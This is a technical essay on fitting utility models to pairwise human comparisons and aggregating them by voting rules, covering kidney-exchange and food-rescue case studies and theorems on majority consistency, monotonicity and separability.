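|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | None | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | None | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | None | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
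| 70 | Five drinks a day | None | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Every worker compared every pair, so the data are balanced and the fit has to rank the profiles by total wins, as Borda would.

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. About 62 per cent of pairs found a match with or without the weights. Without the weights, the rate was about the same for every profile, but with them, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change affected pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, because the other pairs usually find a match anyway.

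The top score is more than four times the second, but Freedman and colleagues point out that this does not make saving the first patient four times as important. A score reflects how often people choose a profile, and therefore how widely they agree, not how much they think is at stake. If all 289 workers had slightly preferred one profile to every other, its fitted score would have had no upper limit.

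When Freedman and colleagues replaced the fitted weights with evenly spaced ones, running from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, the simulated matches hardly changed. The sizes of the weights could have mattered, because the algorithm adds up the weights of the patients in each solution. Suppose one solution saves a patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile, while another saves two patients with the second-ranked profile. The first solution scores higher under the fitted weights, by 1.003 to 0.472, but the second scores higher under the evenly spaced ones, by 1.998 to 1.993. In the simulations, the order of the profiles accounted for nearly the whole effect, so voting conditions, which mostly concern order, are relevant to this system even if the gaps between its scores are unreliable.

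Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. The workers may not represent the public, and they had no expert advice on, for example, the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. They also never compared different numbers of patients, so the weights only break ties.

A fixed order also means that the top profile wins every tie against a single rival, although it lost 6 per cent of its comparisons. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) fitted a distribution of attribute weights to the same answers. For each pair that enters the exchange, the revised algorithm draws a random set of weights and uses it to score the possible recipients of that pair's kidney. Recipients had a median average rank of 3.24 out of eight, compared with 3.66 under the single model and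 4.06 with no priorities, and the total number of matches barely changed. This comparison favours the new algorithm, because the ranks come from the same random draws that the algorithm uses to choose recipients. The comparison also does not test whether the people surveyed would prefer a random draw from their opinions to a fixed order.

### One model for each stakeholder

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, passes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations that serve people in need. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with the charity on an algorithm to recommend recipients. The main difficulty was that sending food where the need is greatest can mean longer drives for volunteers.

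The algorithm used 23 models, from three members of staff, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (one couple counted as a single volunteer) and six donors. Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation, given details such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the date of the last delivery. Thirteen later answered another 50 to 100. Lee and colleagues fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model to each participant's answers, in which utility was a weighted sum of the features, as in the Moral Machine system. Participants could also write their own scoring rule and then choose between that rule and the fitted model.

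For the 14 people who completed a test of 50 new comparisons, the fitted models predicted 83 per cent of answers on average, with a range of 56 to 94 per cent. The handwritten rules averaged 78 per cent. Ten of the 15 people who had both kinds of model chose the fitted one. One participant preferred his own rule even though it matched only 76 per cent of his answers, against 90 per cent for the fitted model, because he thought policy should come from principles rather than individual cases. A member of staff found that she had favoured practical matters such as travel time in her answers, but poverty and income in her written rule. It is not obvious which was her true preference.

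For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. The participants suggested weights that averaged 46 per cent for staff, 24 for recipients, 19 for volunteers and 11 for donors. Each of the three staff members therefore has more than eight times the influence of each donor. A human dispatcher sees the top 12 organisations and makes the final choice.

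Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its first choices with the dispatchers' choices. The Gini index measures inequality on a scale from 0, when every organisation receives the same amount, to 100, when one organisation receives everything.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the lower half of recipients | About 5% | About 20% |
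| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The simulation imposed only some of the constraints that dispatchers faced, such as opening hours and the types of food an organisation accepts. Choosing recipients at random would have spread donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but it would not have favoured poorer areas. Lee and colleagues did not test a pooled model or another voting rule, so their results do not show that Borda or keeping the models separate caused the improvement.

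Participants said the process made them trust the algorithm and the charity more, and eight became more sympathetic to the charity's difficulties. But one volunteer lost some trust in the charity when she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. Staff learned that some volunteers cared less about travel time than the staff had assumed. Several people called Borda democratic or liked that it gave every organisation a score, but some could not think of an alternative to compare it with. The group was small and self-selected, and did not include the people who eat the food.

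The two systems are more similar than they look. A complete set of predicted rankings is balanced data, so a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to the predictions, with the same weights for each person, would rank the organisations exactly as Borda does. Every worker could compare every pair of the eight profiles, but nobody can do that for hundreds of organisations, so the individual models predict the missing answers. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that their axiomatic results might justify pooling the original answers in the food system too. This could improve accuracy because each person supplies so few answers, though one model would then have to represent the whole group.

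### Which voting rule tolerates prediction errors

Virtual democracy is the practice of predicting each person's preferences with a learned model and feeding the predictions to a voting rule. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) developed its theory for the food project, studying which voting rules are likely to produce the same ranking from the predictions as from people's true preferences. This question did not arise for the Moral Machine system because it averaged people's models, which makes most reasonable rules agree.

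They describe the errors with the Mallows model, but each voter has their own true ranking instead of there being one behind all the votes. The prediction for each voter is a noisy copy of that voter's true ranking, and a φ near 1 again means a lot of noise.

To apply the theory, one has to work out φ from the accuracy of the models, which Kahng and colleagues put at about 90 per cent, somewhat above the average that Lee and colleagues report. The simplest approach would be to assume that the models order neighbours in a ranking correctly 90 per cent of the time, which gives φ = 1/9. But then a mistake about two organisations 30 places apart would be almost impossible. Kahng and colleagues instead treat 90 per cent as the accuracy on the alternatives in first place and in place κ of a voter's true ranking, and prove that

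accuracy = κ/(1 − φ^κ) − (κ − 1)/(1 − φ^(κ−1))

At 90 per cent accuracy, φ is about 0.71 if κ is 10 and about 0.90 if κ is 30. When κ is 30, a prediction orders neighbours correctly only 53 per cent of the time. Kahng and colleagues assume only that some value of κ makes the model's errors about as frequent as the real ones. They do not claim that the test questions compared first place with place κ.

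Their first theorem concerns Borda. Fix an accuracy above one half and any ε > 0. Then there is a constant T such that, if a's true Borda score per voter exceeds b's by at least 2Tκ log κ, Borda ranks a above b on the predictions with probability at least

1 − ε^n

where n is the number of voters. The risk of a reversal therefore falls exponentially as voters are added.

The proof first shows that the chance of a prediction moving an alternative down s or more places in one voter's ranking is at most φ^s/(1 − φ), and the same bound holds for moving it up. If a's average score is 2s points above b's, their order can change only if a's average falls by at least s or b's rises by at least s. Either event requires a total movement of at least ns places across the n voters. The errors are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and each way of dividing ns places among the voters has a probability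 of at most φ^(ns)/(1 − φ)^n. There are many such ways, but if s is large enough, their number grows too slowly to offset the factor φ^(ns).

The theorem requires a gap because the errors do not cancel completely, even in a huge electorate. Errors can only move a first-place alternative down and a last-place one up, so predicted scores shrink towards the middle. With three alternatives, all scores shrink in the same proportion, so the Borda order does not change. With four or more, the proportions differ slightly, which can reverse a close result.

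The theorem does not give a practical value for T, so Kahng and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 voters and 40 alternatives. When the voters' true rankings clustered around a single order, Borda reversed no pairs for φ up to 0.3. At φ = 0.4, the error rate was below 1 per cent even for the closest pairs. At φ = 0.9, it was near one half for the closest pairs but fell quickly as the gap in scores widened. When voters were split evenly between an order and its reverse, the error rate for the closest pairs at φ = 0.4 was above 30 per cent, probably because many alternatives then have almost the same score.

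### How predictions can overturn a majority

The second theorem covers every rule that satisfies PMC, including the Kemeny and Copeland rules. For any φ between 0 and 1 and any number of alternatives above two, there are electorates in which every majority is substantial and the majorities form a ranking, but all these rules will probably return a different ranking when applied to the predictions. The probability of this error approaches 1 as the electorate grows.

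The construction needs only two groups of voters. Suppose that 55 per cent of a large electorate rank the alternatives a, b, c and the other 45 per cent rank them b, c, a. With φ = 0.5, the predictions change the pairwise results as follows:

| Comparison | True support | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 55% | 47.4% |
| a over c | 55% | 56.9% |
| b over c | 100% | 66.7% |

The true majorities give the order a, b, c, but the predicted ones give b, a, c. In the first group, where a and b are neighbours, a prediction reverses them a third of the time, compared with only 24 per cent in the second group, where they are at opposite ends. Candidate a therefore loses more votes to these errors than b does. Adding voters makes the wrong majority more certain. Borda returns b, a, c in both cases.

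More alternatives make the effect stronger, because the second group can rank *a* much further below *b*. With 40 alternatives and φ = 0.9, the same construction can reverse a majority of 94 per cent.

PMC can thus be harmful for a rule that works from predictions, because the rule must follow the predicted majorities even if they result from prediction errors and the people concerned would have voted the other way. This weakens one objection to fitted utilities, which is that they also violate PMC.

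In the example, Borda and every PMC rule return the same ranking from the predictions, so the argument does not show that Borda recovers the true majority order more often. Borda counts as robust because it would also rank b above a when given the true preferences, even though 55 per cent prefer a to b. Anyone who thinks a should come first gains nothing by switching to Borda. Robustness alone is also too easy to achieve, since a rule that always ranked the alternatives alphabetically would never be affected by a prediction error. Robustness can support Borda only for someone who already accepts its result on the true preferences.

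Kahng and colleagues simulated only Borda, so they did not test how often PMC rules fail on more typical electorates. They expect their positive theorem to extend to other scoring rules that give strictly more points for each higher place. They chose Borda partly because it is easy to explain. The charity's staff can see how each group of stakeholders ranked an organisation on average, and the Borda score can be calculated from those averages and the groups' weights.

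### Independent errors and linear utilities

Both theorems assume that the errors in different people's predictions are independent and follow the same Mallows model. The charity's system combines only 23 models, with unequal weights. If the models' errors are independent and equally large, the system averages them out about as well as 12 equally weighted models would.

Errors that several models share are a more serious problem, because adding voters does not remove them. The models learn weights for the same few features, so if a relevant feature is missing, many of them may err in the same direction. Errors within one person's predicted ranking are also correlated. A model that gives poverty too little weight ranks every organisation in a poor area too low, whereas the Mallows model treats each reversed pair as a separate mistake.

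Assuming linear utilities may cause shared error, and the kidney data test this assumption only in part. Freedman and colleagues also fitted a model in which each attribute adds a fixed amount to a profile's utility. Their table appears to list the resulting scores against the wrong profiles, since the score for a 70-year-old with no other drawback is exactly the product of the scores for heavy drinking and for cancer. With the labels corrected, the linear model gives the same order as the table above and reproduces each profile's share of wins to within two percentage points. But each attribute had only two values, so the data cannot show, for instance, whether ten extra years matter more at 60 than at 30.

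Several participants in the food project gave medium-sized organisations more points than either small or large ones, which a linear utility cannot represent. When Lee and colleagues added squared features, the models matched the shape of people's preferences better but predicted their choices slightly worse. They attribute the worse predictions to having too few answers to fit the extra weights. Linear utilities may therefore have been the best choice for 40 to 150 comparisons per person, even if they do not accurately describe how people decide.

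Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) return to kidney allocation with a more flexible model in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. They draw on interviews in which people described their shortcuts. Some cared only whether a patient had any dependants, not how many, and others counted the attributes in each patient's favour. In the model, a person first transforms each feature, for example by reducing the number of dependants to yes or no, and then compares the transformed features by a fixed rule such as Bradley–Terry. How one feature is transformed may depend on another. On kidney-allocation choices, these models were at least as accurate as earlier ones, and their learned transformations can be read as decision rules.

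Cousins and colleagues also justify their model with axioms, but their axioms restrict one person's choice probabilities, whereas those of Noothigattu and colleagues restrict what an estimator does with a dataset. One of Cousins and colleagues' axioms, weak transitivity, requires that the chances of choosing a over b and b over c determine the chance of choosing a over c. In the Bradley–Terry model, for instance, if the first two chances are both 75 per cent, the chance of choosing a over c is 90 per cent.

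If many people care only whether a patient has dependants, the linear models fitted to each person will make similar mistakes. A linear model has to count a fourth child as much as the first, so it will tend to overrate patients with large families. Borda would add up these mistakes across voters, and a larger electorate would not cancel them.

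## Unanimity and responsiveness: the positive theorems of 2020

The kidney project fitted one utility model to the answers of 289 people. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, Noothigattu and colleagues treat this kind of fit as a voting rule and ask which axioms it satisfies. The rule takes a set of pairwise comparisons and returns the ranking by fitted utility. The paper's two positive theorems concern Pareto efficiency and monotonicity.

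### Why pooled data need axioms

Pooling weakens the statistical case for maximum likelihood, because pooled data usually do not follow the assumed model even if every contributor does. Suppose one person has utilities of 4, 2 and 0 for a, b and c, another has utilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and each answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If both compare every pair equally often, then in the pooled data a beats b 72 per cent of the time, b beats c 72 per cent and a beats c 79 per cent. No single set of utilities fits all three figures, because a Bradley–Terry model that matches the first two predicts 86 per cent for the third.

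Noothigattu and colleagues let each person have their own utilities and their own function F, and ask which properties are still guaranteed when a single model is fit to everyone's pooled comparisons.

The theorems require F to be continuous and strictly increasing, but F need not come from a distribution of errors. These conditions are enough for Pareto efficiency, while monotonicity also requires F to be differentiable and log-concave. The slope of log F at d measures how strongly a comparison pushes the two utilities apart when the winner's utility exceeds the loser's by d. In the Bradley–Terry model the slope is 1 − F(d), which is 0.88 when the winner's utility is 2 below the loser's and 0.12 when it is 2 above. Log-concavity means this push never gets stronger as the winner's lead grows. Azari Soufiani and colleagues had used a similar condition for rankings, proving that log-concave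 error densities, such as the normal and Gumbel densities, make the log-likelihood concave.

### A workable definition of unanimity

The simplest version of Pareto efficiency for pooled counts would require a to rank at least as high as b whenever a has beaten b and b has never beaten a. Noothigattu and colleagues reject this with an example in which a beat b 100 times, b beat c once and c beat a once. The condition would require βa ≥ βb, βb ≥ βc and βc ≥ βa, so all three utilities would have to be equal despite the 100 wins. The Bradley–Terry fit instead puts c 2.34 below a and b 2.34 below c, which agrees with the 100 wins but contradicts the two single comparisons.

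Their own definition applies to a and b if

#{a≻b} > #{b≻a}

and, for every other alternative x,

#{a≻x} > #{b≻x} and #{x≻a} < #{x≻b}

Pareto efficiency then requires βa ≥ βb in every maximum likelihood estimate. The definition suits a pool in which everyone has a higher utility for a than for b. Each person is then more likely to choose a over x than b over x, so the pooled counts almost certainly meet the condition if there are enough comparisons and a and b are compared with each alternative x about equally often. In the example of two people with different strengths of preference, both prefer a to b and b to c. The theorem therefore guarantees that the fit recovers their shared order, although the fitted model is wrong.

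The proof swaps two utilities. Suppose that a and b meet the condition but some estimate has βa < βb. Exchange the two values and leave the rest alone. The results of a and b against an opponent x then change the log-likelihood in two ways. Their wins over x change it by

(#{a≻x} − #{b≻x}) × (log F(βb − βx) − log F(βa − βx))

Both factors are positive, because a has more wins over x and βb is the larger utility. The swap gives the better chance of beating x to the alternative that beat x more often. The defeats of a and b by x also add a positive amount, since a lost to x less often, and so do the comparisons between a and b. The swapped utilities therefore fit the data better, which contradicts the assumption that the original ones were a maximum likelihood estimate.

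The definition allows a and b to tie, but a tie cannot occur if F is smooth and has a positive slope at zero. Raising a's utility slightly and lowering b's by the same amount would then improve the fit.

### Counts, shares and missing estimates

In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Noothigattu and colleagues, two reviewers thought the axiom's condition was too strict. In one reviewer's example, a beat b 100–1, x beat a 100–2, and x beat b 99–1. The Bradley–Terry fit returns the order x, a, b, which seems obvious, but the axiom does not apply because x beat a 100 times and b only 99 times. In their *Author Response*, Noothigattu and colleagues accept the example but say they designed the condition for pooled data. The objection shows that the guarantee covers few datasets, but it does not reveal an error in the fit.

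The other reviewer suggested comparing ratios instead of counts. Suppose a won 99 of 100 comparisons with x, while b won 10,000 of 100,000. Judged by shares, a did far better, but b has more wins, so the condition fails. The suggestion is reasonable, but the ordinary fit would violate an axiom based on shares. Consider four alternatives with these results:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| a against b | 6–4 |
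| a against c | 500–500 |
| a against d | 5–5 |
| b against c | 4–6 |
| b against d | 400–600 |
| c against d | 100–900 |

Here a beats b, and a wins a larger share of its comparisons with c and with d than b does. Yet the Bradley–Terry fit puts b about 1.6 above a. Three thousand comparisons imply that a is level with c, d is far above c, and b is only a little below d. The 30 comparisons that favour a cannot outweigh them, and it is hard to argue that they should.

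*Author Response* suggests that an axiom of this kind might hold if the method first normalised the counts so that every pair had equal weight. The axiom does hold, because the swap argument works for any non-negative weights, including shares. *Author Response* also warns that normalising could do harm elsewhere, and the table shows an example. With equal weights, a result based on ten comparisons counts as much as one based on a thousand, and *a* moves above *b*.

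The reviewer also pointed out that an estimate may not exist. If a beat every other alternative and every other alternative beat b, the likelihood has no maximum at finite utilities. *Author Response* makes the axiom conditional on the existence of an estimate, but this does not help a method that must always return one. In *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) add a Gaussian prior, which adds Σβx²/2σ² to the loss, and prove that a unique estimate then always exists. Exchanging two utilities does not change this penalty, so the argument for Pareto efficiency still works.

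### Gaining on every alternative

For monotonicity, take two datasets that differ only in that the second contains more wins of a over b, and suppose each has a unique estimate. Write β for the utilities fitted to the first dataset and β* for those fitted to the second. Monotonicity requires, for every alternative x,

β*a − β*x ≥ βa − βx and β*b − β*x ≤ βb − βx

Proving only that a gains on b would be much easier. The difficulty is that refitting the model may change every other utility, so a could in principle gain on b while falling behind c. The earlier proof for Bradley–Terry does not extend to other models.

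Noothigattu and colleagues explain the idea with three alternatives, fixing a's utility at zero. Extra wins for a over b then cannot raise b's utility. If they did, the old utilities would fit the extra comparisons better than the new utilities would, and the old comparisons at least as well, so the new utilities would not be the best fit.

Let ψ(z) be the best utility for c when b's utility is z. Comparisons between a and b do not affect ψ, because they do not involve c. Log-concavity makes ψ increasing. If b's utility rises, c's wins over b become more surprising and push c's utility up more, while c's losses to b push it down less. Adding wins for a over b lowers b's utility or leaves it unchanged, so c's utility does not rise either, in absolute terms or relative to a's.

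With more alternatives, c and d also affect each other, so this argument is not enough. Noothigattu and colleagues prove the general case by contradiction in their appendix. They assume that some group of alternatives has gained on a. On the old data, raising this group while keeping the rest fixed would have made the fit worse. On the new data, the rest are lower or unchanged relative to a, so by concavity the same rise worsens the fit at least as much. Moving the group back would therefore improve the new fit, which is impossible.

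### Comparisons as an electrical network

A shorter argument, which is not in the 2020 paper, is available if log F has a continuous and strictly negative second derivative, as it does in the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller models. Write k(d) for minus that second derivative, and give each pair the weight

w(x,y) = #{x≻y} k(βx − βy) + #{y≻x} k(βy − βx)

The matrix of the loss's second derivatives is a weighted graph Laplacian. Its entry for two different alternatives x and y is −w(x,y), and its diagonal entry for x is the sum of w(x,y) over all other alternatives y. The weights are nonnegative because F is log-concave. The same matrix describes an electrical network in which w(x,y) is the conductance of the wire between x and y.

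Now add one win of a over b gradually, as a fraction that grows from 0 to 1. Let v(x) be the rate at which x's utility changes. The utilities must stay at the minimum of the loss throughout, so

Σ w(x,y) (v(x) − v(y)) = I for x = a, −I for x = b, and 0 for every other x

The sum runs over y, and I is the slope of log F at βa − βb. The weight w(a,b) includes the part of the new comparison added so far. These are the equations for a current I that enters the network at a and leaves at b, with v as the voltage.

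For any alternative x other than a and b, the equation makes v(x) a weighted average of the rates of the alternatives compared with x. So v(x) can be the highest rate only if all those neighbours share it, and then their neighbours must share it too. Since comparisons link all the alternatives, this chain reaches a or b. But b cannot have the highest rate, because current leaves there, which puts its rate below the average of its neighbours' rates. So a has the highest rate, and by the same reasoning b has the lowest. Adding up the changes from 0 to 1 proves monotonicity.

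With the earlier results of 6–4, 6–4 and 9–1, one more win of a over b makes the first result 7–4 and ties a and b in the Bradley–Terry fit. The lead of a over c grows from 1.03 to 1.10, and b's shrinks from 1.17 to 1.10. As in the network, c's movement lies between those of a and b.

Similar reasoning appears in later work. Fageot and colleagues proved in 2023 that a family of generalised Bradley–Terry models, which also accept graded answers such as "much better", is monotone under a Gaussian prior. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, identify the graph Laplacian explicitly and liken each comparison to a heat pump. The 2020 theorem already covered Thurstone–Mosteller, which lies outside the generalised Bradley–Terry family, although they describe that family as the only models proved monotone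 until then. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) uses the network instead to bound the error in an estimated utility gap. The bound grows with the square root of the electrical resistance between the two alternatives, so a gap is easier to estimate if many chains of comparisons connect them.

Both theorems assume that each alternative has its own free utility, and both can fail if a model computes utilities from features. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* that a weaker property still holds under mild conditions: adding an a≻b comparison with a very small weight does not reduce a's lead over b.

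### A failure without log-concavity

Two reviewers asked what happens if F is not log-concave. *Author Response* agrees that it would be desirable to know more, but gives no example. The network argument suggests where to look for one. With three alternatives, its equations give the rate at which a gains on c as

I w(b,c) / (w(a,b) w(a,c) + w(a,b) w(b,c) + w(a,c) w(b,c))

The denominator is positive at any minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction, so a's score falls relative to c's if w(b,c) is negative. Log-concavity ensures that w(b,c) is never negative.

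Errors from the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, can make a weight negative. With a suitable scale, F(d) = 1/2 + arctan(d)/π. A more extreme upset then exerts less force, as if it were a fluke. The force is 0.64 when the winner's utility is 1 below the loser's, 0.43 when it is 2 below, and 0.19 when it is 5 below.

Suppose a and b split 100 comparisons evenly, a beat c 90–10, and c beat b 10–0. In the Cauchy fit, a scores 1.51 above c, and c's ten wins over b are large upsets. If a then wins 50 more comparisons against b, b's score falls closer to c's. The ten upsets become less extreme, so they pull c's score up more strongly, and a's lead over c shrinks to 1.35 even though c took no part in the new comparisons. The model still satisfies Pareto efficiency, because the swap argument needs only an increasing F.

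### Does an answer always help the person who gives it?

A reviewer disputed the idea that monotonicity gives people an incentive to participate, using an example from Elo ratings, the chess system based on a similar model. If player A is rated 2000 and player B 100, the usual Elo formula gives B about a 1 in 56,000 chance of winning. If luck plays a larger part than the formula assumes and B's real chance is 1 in 1,000, A loses rating points on average by playing. A then has a reason to decline the game, even though winning it would never lower A's rating.

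*Author Response* answers that in the Elo example the alternatives themselves decide whether to compete, whereas the paper is about voters who report opinions on alternatives. The response argues that such a voter can be sure that an extra comparison moves the result closer to their own opinion.

The distinction is sound, but even under monotonicity, honest answers can hurt a voter's favourite. In the earlier example, with results of 6–4, 6–4 and 9–1, the Bradley–Terry fit puts b narrowly ahead of a. If six more people, who all rank the alternatives b, a, c, answer only the question about a and c, they truthfully choose a, and a's record against c improves from 6–4 to 12–4. The first five answers bring a level with b, and the sixth puts a ahead. Their honest answers have moved their favourite out of first place, so they would have done better not to answer. This can happen because monotonicity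 requires a to gain on every alternative, including any that the voter prefers to a.

A comparison between two alternatives can also change the order of two others. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted the Thurstone–Mosteller model to random data on four alternatives and varied the number of wins of b over c from 0 to 100. In one of their three examples, a and d changed places.

They also consider a voter who comes to like *a* more while their other utilities stay the same. The pooled utility of *a* should then rise relative to every other alternative. They argue that it will with high probability if the voter makes many comparisons, spread evenly over all the pairs. A reviewer doubted that *a* would gain wins against every opponent, and *Author Response* points to the assumption of even coverage. That assumption is demanding. Moral Machine users answered about 14 questions each, so a single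 user's change of mind might not have altered any answer in the data.

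## Majority and merged data: the negative theorems of 2020

Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that fitted utility models violate pairwise majority consistency (PMC) and separability. In the earlier example with results of 6–4, 6–4 and 9–1, the Bradley–Terry fit violated PMC. The 2020 theorems show that the other standard noise models violate it too.

### A majority order that the fit overrules

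PMC applies if one can number the alternatives x1, x2, … so that

#{xi≻xj} > #{xj≻xi} whenever i < j

It then requires every maximum likelihood estimate to satisfy βxi ≥ βxj for all i < j. The inequality is weak, so ties are allowed.

In Noothigattu and colleagues' example, a beat b 3–2, a beat c 3–2 and b beat c 10–1. The majorities form the ranking a, b, c, but the Thurstone–Mosteller and Bradley–Terry fits both put b first. With a's utility fixed at 0, the Thurstone–Mosteller fit gives 0.217 for b and −0.751 for c, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives 0.316 and −1.256.

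The Bradley–Terry figures are easy to check, because at the best fit every alternative's expected wins must equal its actual wins.

| Pair | Actual result | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 3–2 | 2.11–2.89 |
| a against c | 3–2 | 3.89–1.11 |
| b against c | 10–1 | 9.11–1.89 |

The expected wins add up to 6 for a, 12 for b and 3 for c, which are the actual totals.

Alternative b overtakes a as it gains wins over c, starting from a 1–1 result between b and c. By monotonicity, each win raises b and lowers c relative to every other alternative, while a's nearly even results against both keep it from moving far from either. After b's fourth win over c, every pair has met five times and a and b have six wins each, so the Bradley–Terry fit ties them. The fifth win puts b ahead in that model, whereas four are enough in the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

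### Why the standard models all fail

The general theorem covers every F that is strictly increasing, strictly log-concave and differentiable. Its proof starts from data in which a wins five of its ten comparisons with b and five of its ten with c, while b beats c 100 times and loses once.

In the best fit, a must then lie halfway between b and c. If it lay closer to one of them, placing it that close to the other instead would fit equally well, because a has the same record against both. Strict log-concavity makes the average of two equally good fits better than either, so neither could be the best. b must also lie above c, since otherwise raising b relative to c would improve the fit. The order is therefore b, a, c, with a definite gap between b and a.

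If a gains a small fraction ε of an extra win over each opponent, the majority order becomes a, b, c. But the fitted utilities change continuously with the data, so for small ε the fit still ranks b first. Multiplying every count by a suitable whole number removes the fractions and leaves the fit unchanged.

In the Bradley–Terry model, *a* can come second even if it beats both *b* and *c* by a margin as wide as 13–5.

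The result also holds for more than three alternatives, a question the same reviewer raised because the proof uses only three. To extend the proof, one can multiply the counts among a, b and c by a large number and then add further alternatives, each losing 2–1 to every alternative above it. The majorities still form a ranking, and the new comparisons are too few to move b below a.

### How often the majority order loses

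Noothigattu and colleagues considered three alternatives with majority order a, b, c and drew the winner's share on each pair uniformly between one half and one. The Thurstone–Mosteller fit violated pairwise majority consistency (PMC) in 17.8 per cent of these datasets, and the Bradley–Terry fit did so in 16.6 per cent.

The Bradley–Terry rate has an exact value if every pair meets equally often. Let x, y and z be the amounts by which a's share against b, a's share against c and b's share against c exceed one half. The fit ranks by total wins, and the shares add up to

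1 + x + y for a, 1 − x + z for b, and 1 − y − z for c

So b passes a if z > 2x + y, and c passes b if x > y + 2z. The third alternative can never pass the first. Rescale x, y and z to run from 0 to 1. For a given z, the points with 2x + y < z form a triangle with sides z/2 and z along the axes, and so an area of z²/4. The volume of the first region is

∫₀¹ z²/4 dz = 1/12

The second region has the same volume, and the two do not overlap. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore violates PMC in exactly one-sixth of cases (16.7 per cent), which matches the sampled figure. In half of these violations it puts the wrong alternative first, and in the other half it only swaps second and third place.

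This calculation shows that the failure does not require unequal numbers of comparisons, contrary to a later reading of the theorem. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, write that the 2020 results "strongly depend on varying the number of comparisons" between pairs, and Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, say much the same. The published example does have unequal counts, with 11 comparisons for one pair and five for each of the others. But Xiao and colleagues also point out that the fit follows the Borda count, and Borda violates PMC on balanced data.

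With three alternatives and balanced data, the Bradley–Terry fit can put b above a only if a's majority over b is below 75 per cent, because z cannot exceed one half before rescaling. Unequal counts remove this limit. In the example from Duchi and colleagues, the fit ranked c above b although b had beaten c in all four of their comparisons. A fourth alternative also allows larger reversals, even with balanced data. Suppose a beats b 90–10 and beats c and d 51–49 each, while b beats c and d 99–1 each and c beats d 51–49. The majority order is a, b, c, d, but the fit ranks b first because b has 208 wins to a's 192.

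The two models have different failure rates because only Bradley–Terry ranks strictly by wins on balanced data. In any smooth utility model, the best fit satisfies

Σ s(βa − βj) × (a's wins over j − a's expected wins over j) = 0

for every alternative a, where the sum runs over its opponents and s depends on F. In the Bradley–Terry model s is always 1, which gives back the win equation. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model it is 1.60 for equal utilities and 1.81 for a gap of 1, so results between distant alternatives count for more.

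Neither percentage is an estimate for real data, where shares are unlikely to be uniform. If a utility model is true and the utilities differ, the row-total condition of Rajkumar and Agarwal holds, so violations by the Bradley–Terry fit on balanced data disappear as comparisons accumulate. Violations are most common when the alternatives differ little in utility. With three equally good alternatives and many comparisons per pair, chance alone produces a majority ranking three times in four, and the Bradley–Terry fit departs from about a quarter of those rankings. These departures matter little because the rankings don't reflect any real difference between the alternatives.

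### Merging two datasets

Separability requires that if a is strictly above b in the estimates β¹ and β² fitted to two datasets (β¹a > β¹b and β²a > β²b), then a is also strictly above b in every estimate fitted to the combined data.

Noothigattu and colleagues give a counterexample. In the first dataset, a beat c 6–4 and c beat b 100–1. In the second, a again beat c 6–4, and b beat a 100–1. The Thurstone–Mosteller fits are:

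| Data | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 0 | −2.58 | −0.253 |
| Second dataset | 0 | 2.33 | −0.253 |
| Merged | 0 | 0.987 | 1.973 |

In both datasets, a ranks above c, but in the merged data it ranks far below c. The Bradley–Terry fit shows the same reversal, with merged utilities of about 1.95 for b and 3.90 for c.

In each dataset separately, only the ten direct comparisons provide information about how a ranks against c, because b was compared with just one of them. The fit can match the 6–4 result exactly without making any other result less likely. Merging the datasets also connects a and c through b. In 202 comparisons, c almost always beat b and b almost always beat a, while a beat c 12–8 in their 20 direct comparisons. The merged majorities form a cycle, so any ranking must contradict at least one of them, and the 12–8 majority is by far the weakest.

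Counting wins minus losses avoids the reversal only because it already ranks c above a in the first dataset. There c scores 97 and a scores 2, although nearly all of c's lead comes from comparisons with an alternative that was never compared with a.

The general theorem places the same conditions on F as the PMC theorem, and its proof uses the same halfway argument on data like these. Extending it to more alternatives is simpler, because separability does not require a majority on every pair. If a new alternative is compared only with b and wins half of those comparisons, it gets the same utility as b and does not change the other fitted utilities.

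On balanced data, separability fails less often than pairwise majority consistency. With three alternatives, the Thurstone–Mosteller fit violated separability in about 1.5 per cent of random pairs of balanced datasets. Noothigattu and colleagues expect the rate to rise with the number of alternatives, because more pairs of alternatives can then change order.

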